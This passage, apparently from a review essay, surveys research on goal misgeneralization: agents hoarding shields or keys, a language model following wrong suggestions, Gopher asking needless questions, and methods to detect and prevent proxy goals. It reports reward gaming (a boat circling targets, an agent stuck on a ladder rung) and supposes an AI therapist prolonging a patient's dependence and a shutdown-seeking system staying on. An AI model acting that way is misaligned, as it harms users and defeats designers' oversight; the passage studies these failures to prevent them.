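The same process appears in language models, where credit is harder to assign. *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the Go program AlphaGo, explains that simple training methods must identify which of more than 100,000 tokens, or pieces of text, led to a right answer.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact expression for what happens to any behaviour during one training update. They give each output a score $s$ for how strongly it shows the behaviour, and write $\omega$ for the factor by which the update changes that output's probability. If the score of a given output stays fixed, the average level $T$ of the behaviour changes by

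$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

The covariance on the right is positive when the update tends to make outputs that show the behaviour more likely. Suppose an agent chooses shields half the time, and an update multiplies the probability of that choice by 1.2 and that of the alternative by 0.8. The covariance is $0.5 \times 1.2 - 0.5 = 0.1$, so the agent now chooses shields 60% of the time.

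Biologists know this expression as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The expression contains no term for whether the trait caused the success. To show this, Soubki and colleagues simulated a learner with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of the answer. A second property had no effect on reward but was more common among good answers in some versions of the simulation and among bad ones in others. Training made the property more common in the first case and less common in the second.

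Unlike such a passenger, a shield prevents losses while there are monsters. But the update treats the two alike, so it can't mark the shield as useful only on certain grids. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that the equation is a form of bookkeeping. It accounts for each change after the fact and doesn't predict where training will end up.

Their experiment with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, resembles the partner case more closely. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6, and each prompt mentioned an answer that another person had suggested. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the training run. The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions and checked whether changing the suggestion changed the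 model's answer.

Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half of the time ended up following almost every wrong one. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or on models trained without suggestions. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so following the suggestion was better than guessing only in the runs where the models learned to do it.

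The runs with 50% accuracy are the most informative, because half of the training questions carried a wrong suggestion and the reward marked every answer that followed one as a failure. Training therefore did separate the means from its purpose, but the model still learned to follow suggestions. This is probably much easier for a small model to learn in 100 updates than multiplication. The result comes from three training runs at each level of accuracy, all with the same model, so larger models might well do the multiplication instead.

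Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another such framework, meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more common.

### A preference with two parts

A small model shows why training can't always choose between "go to shields" and "go to shields while there are monsters". It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to the Monster Gridworld agents. Suppose an agent has to choose between a shield and an apple with $m$ monsters on the grid, and its preference for the shield is $a + bm$. Here $a$ is a fixed pull towards shields and $b$ is the extra pull that each monster adds. The probability that it chooses the shield is

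$$P(\text{shield}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bm)}}.$$

A preference of 0 gives a probability of one half, and a preference of 4 gives 0.98. The table compares three settings:

| Setting $(a, b)$ | No monsters | 1 monster | 3 monsters | 4 monsters | 5 monsters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

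If every training grid has four monsters, the three agents behave identically and earn the same reward, so training can't separate them. The same is true of any other agent for which $a + 4b = 4$. Letting the number of monsters vary between three and five hardly helps, because the probabilities still differ by no more than about 0.03.

When the monsters are gone, the first agent continues exactly as before, the second chooses shields 88% of the time, and the third has no preference. The second still favours shields because removing the monsters removes only the part of its preference that depended on them. Persistence can therefore be partial, as it was in the 25-step agents. *Goal Misgeneralization* similarly describes a spectrum of goals that fit the training, from always preferring shields to preferring them only when there are monsters, and places these agents in the middle.

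Even the third agent falls short of what a designer would want, since half of its choices on an empty grid are useless. The setting (−4, 2) is much better, because it also gives 0.98 with four monsters but only 0.02 with none. This agent has learned to avoid shields unless there are enough monsters to outweigh that tendency.

Since the reward doesn't decide between these settings, the one the network learns in this model depends on how strongly it registers monsters. The network receives the number of monsters multiplied by a factor $k$, starts with no preference, and trains on grids with four monsters until its preference reaches 4. Each update changes the weight on an input in proportion to the size of that input, so when $k$ is larger, more of the preference comes from the monster input.

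| Strength of the monster signal, $k$ | Resulting $(a, b)$ | Chance of choosing a shield with no monsters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.24, 0.94) | 0.56 |
| 1/4 | (2, 0.5) | 0.88 |
| 1/16 | (3.76, 0.06) | 0.98 |

No value of $k$ leads to (−4, 2). Training on grids with monsters raises both $a$ and $b$, and only grids without monsters can lower $a$ without changing $b$. An agent that starts from zero and never meets a grid without monsters will therefore keep some preference for shields or, at best, become nearly indifferent.

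Real networks have far more than two weights and need not simply add their inputs, but Brown and Young found that a model of the same form predicts how maze agents choose between objects. It gives each colour and shape a weight, adds the weights and converts the total into a probability with the same kind of formula. A bonus for random behaviour stops the total from growing forever. The model describes 298 agents with 57 fitted numbers, some of which set how quickly agents come to value each feature. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. As in the two-number model, the reward did not determine how much credit went to each feature.

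The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests, alternatively, that agents tend to learn the simplest goal that works in training. "Collect shields and apples" takes fewer parameters to encode than a rule that also checks for monsters, so more combinations of weights would produce it, and training would be more likely to find one of them. A comment on the post argues that the order in which an agent learns things matters more. The two-number model fits the comment better, because the three settings lie on the same line and only the path of learning determines which one the agent reaches. The post presents the simplicity explanation as a guess and does not test it.

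*Goal Misgeneralization* includes an example without a neural network, in which an assistant learns to book flights by finding weights for cost, stops and night travel that explain a customer's past choices. The customer, Alice, dislikes all three, with true weights of −1, −5 and −3. Twice she paid more than the cheapest fare and flew at night, because those flights were the only ones without a stop. The weights 1, −5 and 2 explain both choices just as well. An assistant that adopts them will favour expensive night flights and book the worst flight available. Alice accepted the cost and the night travel to get a direct flight, but her choices alone don't show that.

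As the DeepMind researchers point out, the 25-step agents experienced that apples bring points and that shields never do. An agent that learned the rules of the game from this experience and planned ahead could work out that a shield on an empty grid leads to no points. AlphaGo plans ahead by searching. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, its search proposes a better action at every move, which avoids the problem of assigning credit to much earlier moves. The shield agents had no such search. They learned from credit for actions they had taken, and taking shields earned more credit on grids full of monsters.

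A few empty grids in training would break the tie, but perhaps not by enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it can still occur when training comes close to the best average reward without reaching it.

### Keys that open nothing

Keys and Chests, the maze in which agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use, is a particularly clear case because a key's value is easy to calculate. Each chest uses up one key, so with $K$ keys and $C$ chests, an agent can open at most $\min(K, C)$ chests. Another key is worth one chest as long as the agent has collected fewer than $C$ keys, and is worth nothing after that.

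Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. Collecting every key is a good strategy in a training maze with, for example, three keys and six chests, but in a test maze with six keys and three chests, only the first three keys collected are useful.

Even in training, the reward would have only weakly discouraged fetching a surplus key. The discount factor was 0.999, so a chest that the agent opens 50 steps late is still worth about 95% as much. A mouse that loses a point for every step has a much stronger reason not to wander.

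The agent tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which it would have had no reason to do if it sought keys only to open chests. This suggests that it had learned to seek anything that looks like a key. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

They also expect agents to pick up proxies that are simpler than the real goal. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. A learner with limited experience may earn more of the true reward by pursuing such a proxy than by pursuing the goal directly. In the training mazes, an interest in keys helped in this way.

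Langosco and colleagues report that the agent routinely prioritised keys but don't give a frequency, so we know less precisely how strong the effect is. The agent also had no memory, so it had to judge from the current picture alone whether it held enough keys. It may therefore have collected some of the surplus because it had difficulty comparing two numbers on a screen.

### When the reward pays for the means

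An agent can also treat a means as an end because its reward function rewards the means itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) starts with an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If the assistant wrongly concludes that she enjoys them, it will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

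Their formal argument depends on the difference between reward and value. The reward $r$ of a state is what the state is worth in itself. Its value $V_*$ also includes what the state leads to, assuming that the agent acts as well as possible from then on. A learned or handwritten reward $\hat{r}$ conflates the two if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*,$$

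where $\beta$ is greater than 0 and at most 1. The larger $\beta$ is, the more the reward pays for means as well as ends.

Marklund and colleagues show how little conflation it takes to cause trouble with an example of three states:

- **The common state** has a reward of 0. When the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with only a small probability $\varepsilon$ per step.
- **The instrumental state** comes next and has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
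- **The terminal state** has a large reward $M$. The agent then returns to the common state.

The best policy always moves on. It earns an average of

$$\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

per step. With $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, that is about 0.97. Staying in the instrumental state earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

If the reward conflates the two with $\beta = 0.03$, the reward of the instrumental state rises from −1 to about 1.9 (taking the common state as zero), because that state is one step away from 100 points and so has a high value. An agent that stays there collects about 1.9 per step. An agent that moves on collects about 100 at the terminal state but then spends 100 steps on average trying to leave the common state, so it earns about 1.0 per step. The agent that maximizes the faulty reward therefore stays, and gets the worst possible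 score on the true reward. With these numbers, this happens for any $\beta$ above about 0.02.

Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that if the conflation stays above some fixed level, however small, the agent stays forever when $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. They identify two conditions behind this result. States with high reward must be hard to revisit, and the agent must be able to make frequent visits to states with high value but poor reward.

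They also show how such a reward can arise from ordinary training on human choices. People judge a short stretch of behaviour partly by where it is heading, but a common training method assumes that they judge it only by the rewards within it. If people compare single steps from the same starting point, and the data link all the states, the method learns $V_*$ as the reward, up to a constant. In the three-state example, the agent then gets stuck whenever $M$ is more than slightly above 1, at least for small $\varepsilon$.

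Some examples come from actual agents. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward had to fetch a key by way of a ladder, but stayed at the top rung indefinitely. Reaching the top counted as progress and the agent could repeat it without limit, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. In a boat race, designers gave an agent points for hitting targets along the course, and it drove in circles hitting the same ones without finishing. Another agent earned reward for riding a bicycle towards a goal and learned to circle the goal.

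Two further examples are hypothetical. An AI therapist might learn from transcripts that it is good when a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder resists a compulsion for a minute. It could then keep prompting one-minute successes without building up to a cure, which would end the patient's need for it. A system whose purpose is to shut down might earn reward for steps towards shutdown, and so stay on to take more of them.

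The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They leave a more general theory to future work. Designers who write rewards by hand can sometimes avoid the problem by using a known method to add rewards for progress without changing the ranking of policies.

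The result was similar in the shield case, although the reward was correct. An agent that perfectly maximized the Monster Gridworld reward on empty grids would ignore the shields, whereas optimizing the faulty reward more thoroughly would keep the agent at the top of the ladder.

Mixing value into the Monster Gridworld reward would not by itself explain the hoarding either. Once the monsters are gone, a spare shield adds nothing to $V_*$, so the mixture gives no reward for collecting one. The 25-step agent's preference reflects the value shields had on its training grids. However, a cruder mistake could produce hoarding that looks the same on video. If the designers had added half a point for every shield to speed up learning, the agent would have earned reward for hoarding even on a grid without monsters.

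### "What's 6?"

A means can also become separated from its purpose without any reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, the DeepMind researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion adjustable weights, ten examples of a dialogue about arithmetic. In each one, a user asks a computer to evaluate an expression with two unknowns, such as $q + f$. The computer asks for the value of each unknown in turn and then gives the answer. Gopher had to continue in the same way with a new expression. Its weights did not change during the test, so everything it learned about the task came from the text it was given.

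The new expressions had between zero and three unknowns. For each number of unknowns, the researchers generated 100 random prompts and measured how likely Gopher was to continue with a question or an answer. It performed well with one and three unknowns, although none of its examples had those numbers of unknowns. With no unknowns, it still produced questions. Given 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?", and after the user replied with 6, it correctly answered 8. Given 9 − 8, it responded with a question about the value of 8.

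Gopher behaved as if the rule were to ask about every unknown, and to ask at least one question even if nothing was unknown. If it had copied the number of questions, it would have asked two every time. The rule it seemed to follow and the intended one produce the same dialogue in all ten examples, just as the shield rules agree on a grid with four monsters.

Unlike the shield agent, Gopher also had an explicit instruction, since its prompt began by explaining that the computer gives the value of the expression when the values of all variables are known. The examples seem to have outweighed this instruction. Gopher may have been only imitating the form of the dialogue, in which the computer's first line was always a question, without understanding what the questions were for. The test can't rule this out, but the effect on the user is the same.

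Asking before answering is useful when something is missing, and a designer might be glad to see a model do it. Here it added an extra turn to a sum that Gopher could already do. Gopher dates from 2021, so the test is weak evidence of how often newer models ask such questions. But the effect doesn't require reinforcement learning, since ten correct examples that all had something to ask about were enough to produce it.

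## A goal, a habit or a missing skill

Gopher may have asked "What's 6?" to get a reply or only out of habit, but not because it was unable to do the sum. A behaviour that outlasts its purpose can therefore have at least three explanations:

- **A goal.** The agent pursues the proxy, such as holding shields, and uses its skills to get it.
- **A habit.** The agent repeats a response to a familiar cue, such as stepping towards any shield it can see.
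- **A missing skill.** The agent does badly because it can't do anything better in the new situation.

These explanations predict different behaviour when something changes:

| Change | Goal | Habit | Missing skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something blocks the usual way to the proxy | Finds another way | Repeats the old move or gets stuck | No clear prediction |
| The cue disappears, but the agent can still reach the proxy | Keeps pursuing it | Stops | Still does badly |
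| The agent gets a little training on the intended task | Improves quickly | Improves quickly | Improves slowly |

The explanations can also overlap. An agent may fall back on a habit because it lacks the skill to do anything else.

*Goal Misgeneralization* defines goals by behaviour, so an agent that reliably collects shields out of habit counts as pursuing them. A failure caused by a missing skill does not count as goal misgeneralization.

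### What a little tuning could achieve

The DeepMind researchers provisionally define an agent as capable of a task if it can be tuned to perform the task well more quickly than it could learn the task from scratch. Tuning can mean rewording a language model's prompt or briefly training an agent on a small amount of data. The earlier definition by Langosco and colleagues has no such requirement.

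The flight-booking assistant's only adjustable parts are its weights for cost, stops and night travel. Changing them can make it pick the most expensive flight, so it is capable of that. No choice of weights can make it pick the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no input for daytime flights.

The researchers report no tuning test for the shield, partner or tree agent, so the evidence on all three is indirect.

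The shield agent meets the requirement most clearly. It collects apples in training and in the test, and walking to an apple takes the same skill as walking to a shield. The 25-step agents also shifted partly towards apples once the monsters were gone, so their networks already responded to the change, but too weakly. This counts against the objection that they lack a subtler skill, recognizing that an empty monster layer makes shields useless. A further test would be to continue training a 25-step agent on 200-step episodes and count the steps until it behaves like an agent trained on long episodes from the start. If it needed a few million steps, compared with the 3 billion of the original training, it nearly had the skill already.

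The partner agent is a harder case. *Goal Misgeneralization* lists its capabilities as moving through the environment and imitating another agent. To visit the right spheres despite a misleading partner, it would also have to work out the order by trial and error, a skill the paper doesn't list. The agent fails when it has no partner, so following may be all it can do. The researchers point out that it observes its rewards and could in principle notice the problem, but this shows only that the information is available.

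The best reply is that an agent trained in a simpler world eventually became independent. The partner agent had the same main components, but its training worlds kept getting harder while it still depended on the expert, so it may have stopped one stage short of independence. However, the simpler world was an empty square, 20 metres across, with four spheres, while the anti-expert test used five spheres in a larger world with obstacles, where a random guess at the order is four times less likely to be right. Independence was also the last phase of a full training run, which is much more training than quick tuning.

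This case is even harder to judge because the definition does not specify whether "learning it from scratch" can include training with an expert. Agents that trained without an expert never learned to score, so any successful tuning would count as quick compared with them. If an expert is allowed, the tuning would have to be much shorter than a full training run to count as quick.

A missing skill also explains only part of the partner agent's failure. It can explain why the agent earns so little, but not why it keeps collecting penalties. Even an agent that can't find the order could stop after its first sphere and keep its 1 point, because standing still takes no skill.

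The long delay before the tree agent learned restraint is only weak evidence that it lacked the skill. The DeepMind researchers list its capability as felling trees at a given speed, and if it could already vary its speed, restraint would only require slowing down when trees are scarce. The agent also spent much of the delay waiting for trees to reappear, so the delay is a poor measure of how hard restraint is to learn. A fairer test would take the agent at its first peak in reward, train it briefly in thin forests that regrow normally, and check how soon it starts to spare the last trees.

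It is also doubtful that the tree agent had the goal of felling trees as fast as possible. An agent with that goal would have an affinity close to 1 however few trees were left. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports only a "non-trivial" affinity when one to three trees were left. The researchers wanted each example to include a task at which the agent was nearly optimal, and an affinity well below 1 would not meet that standard.

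### Predicting a path from a goal or from fixed responses

Langosco and colleagues separated goal-directed failures from breakdowns using a calculation from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The calculation builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to describe something as having goals when this helps to predict its behaviour. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it's cold" and "keep the room at this temperature" are about equally simple descriptions.

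To turn this into a number, Orseau and colleagues compare two ways of predicting a path $\tau$ through a gridworld:

1. The agent model assumes that the path heads for some goal. It usually takes a best step towards the goal but sometimes slips. The model averages the probability of the path over all the possible goals and all rates of slipping.
2. The device model assumes a table of fixed responses. Each entry gives a move for one combination of the last move and the kind of cell directly ahead. The model averages over all possible tables, again allowing for slips.

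If both models start out equally likely, the probability that the path belongs to an agent is

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)},$$

where $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the path. In the original gridworld, with six kinds of cell and four moves, a table has 24 entries, so there are $4^{24}$ possible tables, or about 280 trillion. A direct walk across open ground to a distant cell favours the agent model. Once the model has the right goal, nearly every step follows from it, whereas a table that depends only on the cell ahead can't explain why the walk turns where it does.

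Langosco and colleagues applied this to four kinds of path on a 20-by-20 grid. The two middle columns show the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Agent model | Device model | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
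| Wanders until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Walks to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

This was an easy test because the researchers generated all four kinds of path with hand-written rules, not trained agents. The breakdown was a random walk of up to 50 steps, which could turn into purposeful movement only if it crossed the memorized route.

The test is also little help in identifying habits like the one that might explain the shield agent's behaviour. "Step towards the nearest shield" is a fixed response, but it depends on the whole grid, and the device model uses only the cell ahead. An agent following this rule would therefore probably count as having a goal. Orseau and colleagues accept such results, pointing out that a network in AlphaGo that merely reacts to the board is still easiest to predict by assuming that it wants to win. The shield agent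 resembles the thermostat because, on an open grid, "step towards the nearest shield" and "get shields" are about equally simple.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, that sensible starting probabilities for the goals are hard to choose, and that the method doesn't naturally fit systems of several agents. These limits would make it difficult to apply to the partner case. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. The shield and tree agents are also in small gridworlds, so someone with recordings of their paths could try the method on them, preferably with a device model that can see the whole grid.

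A newer measure has a property that matters for the anti-expert. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how much better a supposed goal predicts behaviour than random choice does. Take a mouse that chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese with probability $p$, its score is

$$\ln 2 + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

This is 0 for a mouse that chooses at random, 0.19 for one that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and 0.69 for one that always does. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note this symmetry and suggest making the score negative for behaviour that does worse than random. Otherwise, an agent that closely copied an anti-expert could score as high for pursuing the rewarded order as one that copied an expert.

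### A preference that came down to one colour channel

People can misread what an agent prefers even when it has a clear preference. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials where the red line was in the way. Its choices seemed to depend more on colour than on shape.

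*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, examined this preference in more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million test episodes. To make this scale possible, the researchers shrank the mazes to 5 by 5 cells, removed dead ends and redrew the objects in pure colours. These changes cut the time to train an agent on a graphics processor from 40 hours to about 40 minutes.

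They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 mazes. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line over the gem. Most agents remained competent in both tests, reaching an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random.

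The agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. Both work equally well in training, and the random seed can determine which one the agent relies on. An agent that relies on the green channel will tend to miss a red line on a black background but can still see a yellow gem. Choosing the gem then looks like a preference for yellow, although the agent may not detect the line.

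To check this, the researchers trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and made them choose between a red and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, a weaker relationship than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well.

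Another result does not fit the explanation. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the line appeared only in the red channel. They expected these agents to choose consistently between a yellow line and a red gem. Instead, the agents split about evenly between the two, and the researchers could not explain why.

Rare seeds can also produce unusual preferences. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A team that trained ten agents would probably not see one like it.

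Brown and Young found the opposite tendency in their mazes, where shape usually mattered more than colour. They used different objects, colours and image sizes, so the results needn't conflict. However, they trained each agent with a single random seed and relied on the large number of similar training set-ups to even out chance differences. Their agents' consistent preferences don't show that the agents had goals, because fixed tendencies to move towards certain colours and shapes would also produce a consistent ranking.

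The colour-channel study shows that an agent can look as if it has a clear goal when it is only navigating skilfully towards a simple cue.

### Looking inside the agents

Some policies are simple enough to read directly, which would be more informative than inferring them from behaviour. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree, which chooses each move by applying a series of tests to what the agent observes. In the training gridworld, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned to solve only this layout, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. After training on varied layouts, it solved those too, and its policy was still readable. The study calls the original failure goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck is closer to a habit that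 no longer works.

The partner agent's network is much harder to read, but Bhoopchand and colleagues found two neurons in its memory with clear roles. One encodes whether the agent's expert partner is present. The other stays active for as long as the agent is inside a sphere, regardless of whether it is following the expert or has received a positive reward. Neither neuron shows whether the agent registers that a partner is wrong.

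Bhoopchand and colleagues also don't know whether the agent remembers a path through the world or the order of the spheres. They suggest moving the spheres when the expert disappears while keeping their order the same. This would be a good way to tell a goal from a habit, because an agent that remembers the order would go to the new positions, while one that only repeats a path would go to the old ones.

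*Goal Misgeneralization* reports no similar study of the shield or tree agent. The most detailed recent study of a gridworld agent is of GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that sometimes fetched a key it didn't need. Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70% of cells correctly, and its estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were off by less than two cells on average.

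The researchers then checked the model's wrong moves against the reconstructed grids. On average, about 58% of these moves would have been right if the reconstruction had been accurate. An agent can therefore have the right goal and still go the wrong way because it is mistaken about where things are. This would be another kind of missing skill, and someone who tested only the agent's behaviour could mistake it for a wrong goal.

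But this evidence has limits. Overall, the reconstructed grids predicted the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did, possibly because each reconstruction could show only one cell for the agent and one for the goal. Changing the activity in one layer at a time didn't affect the model's choices. They changed only when the researchers altered all the layers together, and then only at certain points in the text. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use in the way the probe's results suggest.

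### The same loss under each label

The shield case is the best evidence for an unintended goal, although a habit of walking towards shields would explain it equally well, and a missing skill is an unlikely explanation. In the partner case, the agent is good at imitation but probably can't find the order by itself, so how to classify it depends on how much tuning the definition allows. The tree agent's behaviour fits a habit best, because training had reinforced cutting down trees while they were plentiful and the agent hadn't yet learned restraint. Whether it could have learned restraint quickly is unknown.

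The label matters for predicting what an agent will do next. Suppose someone put a fence with one gap around the last few trees. An agent with the goal of felling trees would look for the gap, while one that only steps towards the nearest tree might stay pressed against the fence.

The original tree grid had no such fence, so either agent would have cleared it. If trees can't regrow once none are left, the forest is lost whether the agent was pursuing trees, reacting to them or unable to hold back. Similarly, when the partner agent follows an anti-expert, it loses the same number of points whatever makes it follow. These losses require only that the agent is still good at reaching trees or spheres.

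## What ends the behaviour and what leaves it in place

A behaviour that has lost its purpose can change only if training includes situations where it reduces the agent's reward. Designers can include these situations from the start, or retrain the agent once they notice the problem. Retraining is less dependable, because an agent can learn a new task without losing an old preference, and some kinds of caution stop the agent from having the experiences that would correct them.

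### Moving the coin

Longer episodes stopped agents from collecting excess shields, and practice without a partner kept a Goal Cycle agent able to work alone. The DeepMind researchers also tried changing the training in CoinRun, a video game in which agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of seeking the coin. They varied the coin's position during training, and *Goal Misgeneralization* reports the agents' performance averaged over ten random seeds.

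The original failure recurred. When the researchers made the coin invisible, an agent that had only seen coins at the end of the level earned almost the same reward, so it had probably been bumping into coins by accident. Agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins wherever they were.

The coin's position varied only slightly, but it varied often. The researchers spaced the possible positions 10% of a level apart, which puts the coin 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along. An agent that ignored the coin could therefore miss it in about two thirds of its training levels. Moving the coin far less often may be enough. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Langosco's team prevented the failure in CoinRun by moving the coin in only 2% of levels.

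To use this remedy, designers have to foresee which condition will change. Once someone has seen an agent run past a coin, the need to move the coin during training is obvious. *Goal Misgeneralization* gives a harder example, a hypothetical assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. The assistant might keep booking restaurants after she had begun to prefer video calls. Few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training. In practice, a similar oversight left a program that classified photographs of skin lesions more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler.

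The DeepMind researchers also discuss an approach that requires less foresight, in which designers keep many policies that all do well in training and ask a human whenever the policies disagree. This could lead to far too many questions if the policies have to be unanimous. It could also fail silently, because if every policy had trained on 25-step episodes in Monster Gridworld, they might all go for the shield on an empty grid, and nobody would be asked.

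### Searching for the situations that matter

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether the training process itself can find the important variation. Their approach uses regret, which is the gap between the best possible return in a layout $\theta$ and the return that the policy $\pi$ can expect there:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose a mouse always walks to the top-left corner, and the cheese is worth 1 point. The mouse's regret is 0 when the cheese is in that corner and 1 when it is somewhere else, because then the mouse gets nothing but could have had the cheese.

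Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of mazes. If the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of them, the corner-seeking mouse averages 0.99 points and a perfect mouse averages 1. Training rarely finds the best policy, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.02 points of the best average, it may leave the corner-seeking behaviour in place.

The general result is similar. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes that tell the two goals apart, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far below the best possible return training may stop, with returns scaled from 0 to 1. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, at least one policy is good enough for training to stop and still pursues the proxy perfectly afterwards. The damage then depends on the later mazes. If 90% of them have the cheese outside the corner, the corner-seeking mouse's average return falls from 0.99 to 0.1. The theorem proves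 only that training can end with such a policy, not how often it will.

The alternative is to train against an adversary, a program that looks for the mix of mazes $\Lambda$ with the highest regret for the current policy. The agent learns to make even this regret small:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

The adversary would give the corner-seeking mouse only mazes with the cheese outside the corner. The mouse's average regret would then be 1 instead of 0.01, because successes in easier mazes would no longer offset its failures.

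The mouse sees the whole maze, so a policy could in principle do as well as possible in every maze, which makes the lowest possible worst-case regret 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix of mazes, including the mix it meets after training.

The adversary looks for high regret rather than simply low returns because some mazes have walls all around the cheese. An adversary looking for low returns would choose these mazes repeatedly, although the mouse could learn nothing from them. Their regret is 0 because no policy could do better.

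### How well the search works

The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three gridworlds: Keys and Chests, Cheese in the Corner, and Cheese on a Dish. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish share a cell in most training mazes, so a mouse can learn to go to the dish instead of the cheese. The share of training mazes that distinguished the true goal from the proxy ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and some agents trained on none of these mazes or only on them. The researchers tested every agent on 256 mazes in which pursuing the proxy usually led to different behaviour from pursuing the true goal.

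The researchers used two approximate adversaries. The first stores mazes in which the agent's regret is high and makes the agent practise on them repeatedly. The second also makes small random edits to the stored mazes. Both normally estimate the regret in a maze by subtracting the agent's current return from the highest return it has achieved there. The researchers also tried both with the true maximum return, which a separate program calculated for each maze.

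In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training produced corner-seeking mice until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. Every version of the regret method prevented this with 1%, and some did so with less. In Cheese on a Dish, ordinary training needed only about 1%. The editing adversary did best when it had the true maximum return. Its agents then pursued the right goal in all three gridworlds, even when the goals called for different behaviour in only 1 of every 100,000 training mazes.

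The weaker versions failed when mazes that separate the proxy from the goal were very rare, because an adversary can't replay a maze it has never encountered. Editing alone doesn't solve this, since the edits in the main experiments never turned an ordinary maze into one of these. When the researchers allowed such edits, the method worked even with none of these mazes in the original mix. The designers still had to provide edits that could create them, but didn't have to know which mazes would matter.

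In Keys and Chests, the editing adversary with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Suppose a maze has ten keys and three chests, and the agent opens one chest and has never opened more. Its current return equals its highest return so far, so its estimated regret is 0 even though it misses two chests. The adversary therefore moves on to other mazes, as it would if the agent had mastered this one.

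The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare mazes, where designers are least likely to have checked it. The adversary can change only the conditions that the designers let it control. To expose the hoarding in Monster Gridworld, it would need to be able to start an episode without monsters or make the episode longer. It would have trouble if it could only rearrange five monsters on the grid for 25 steps.

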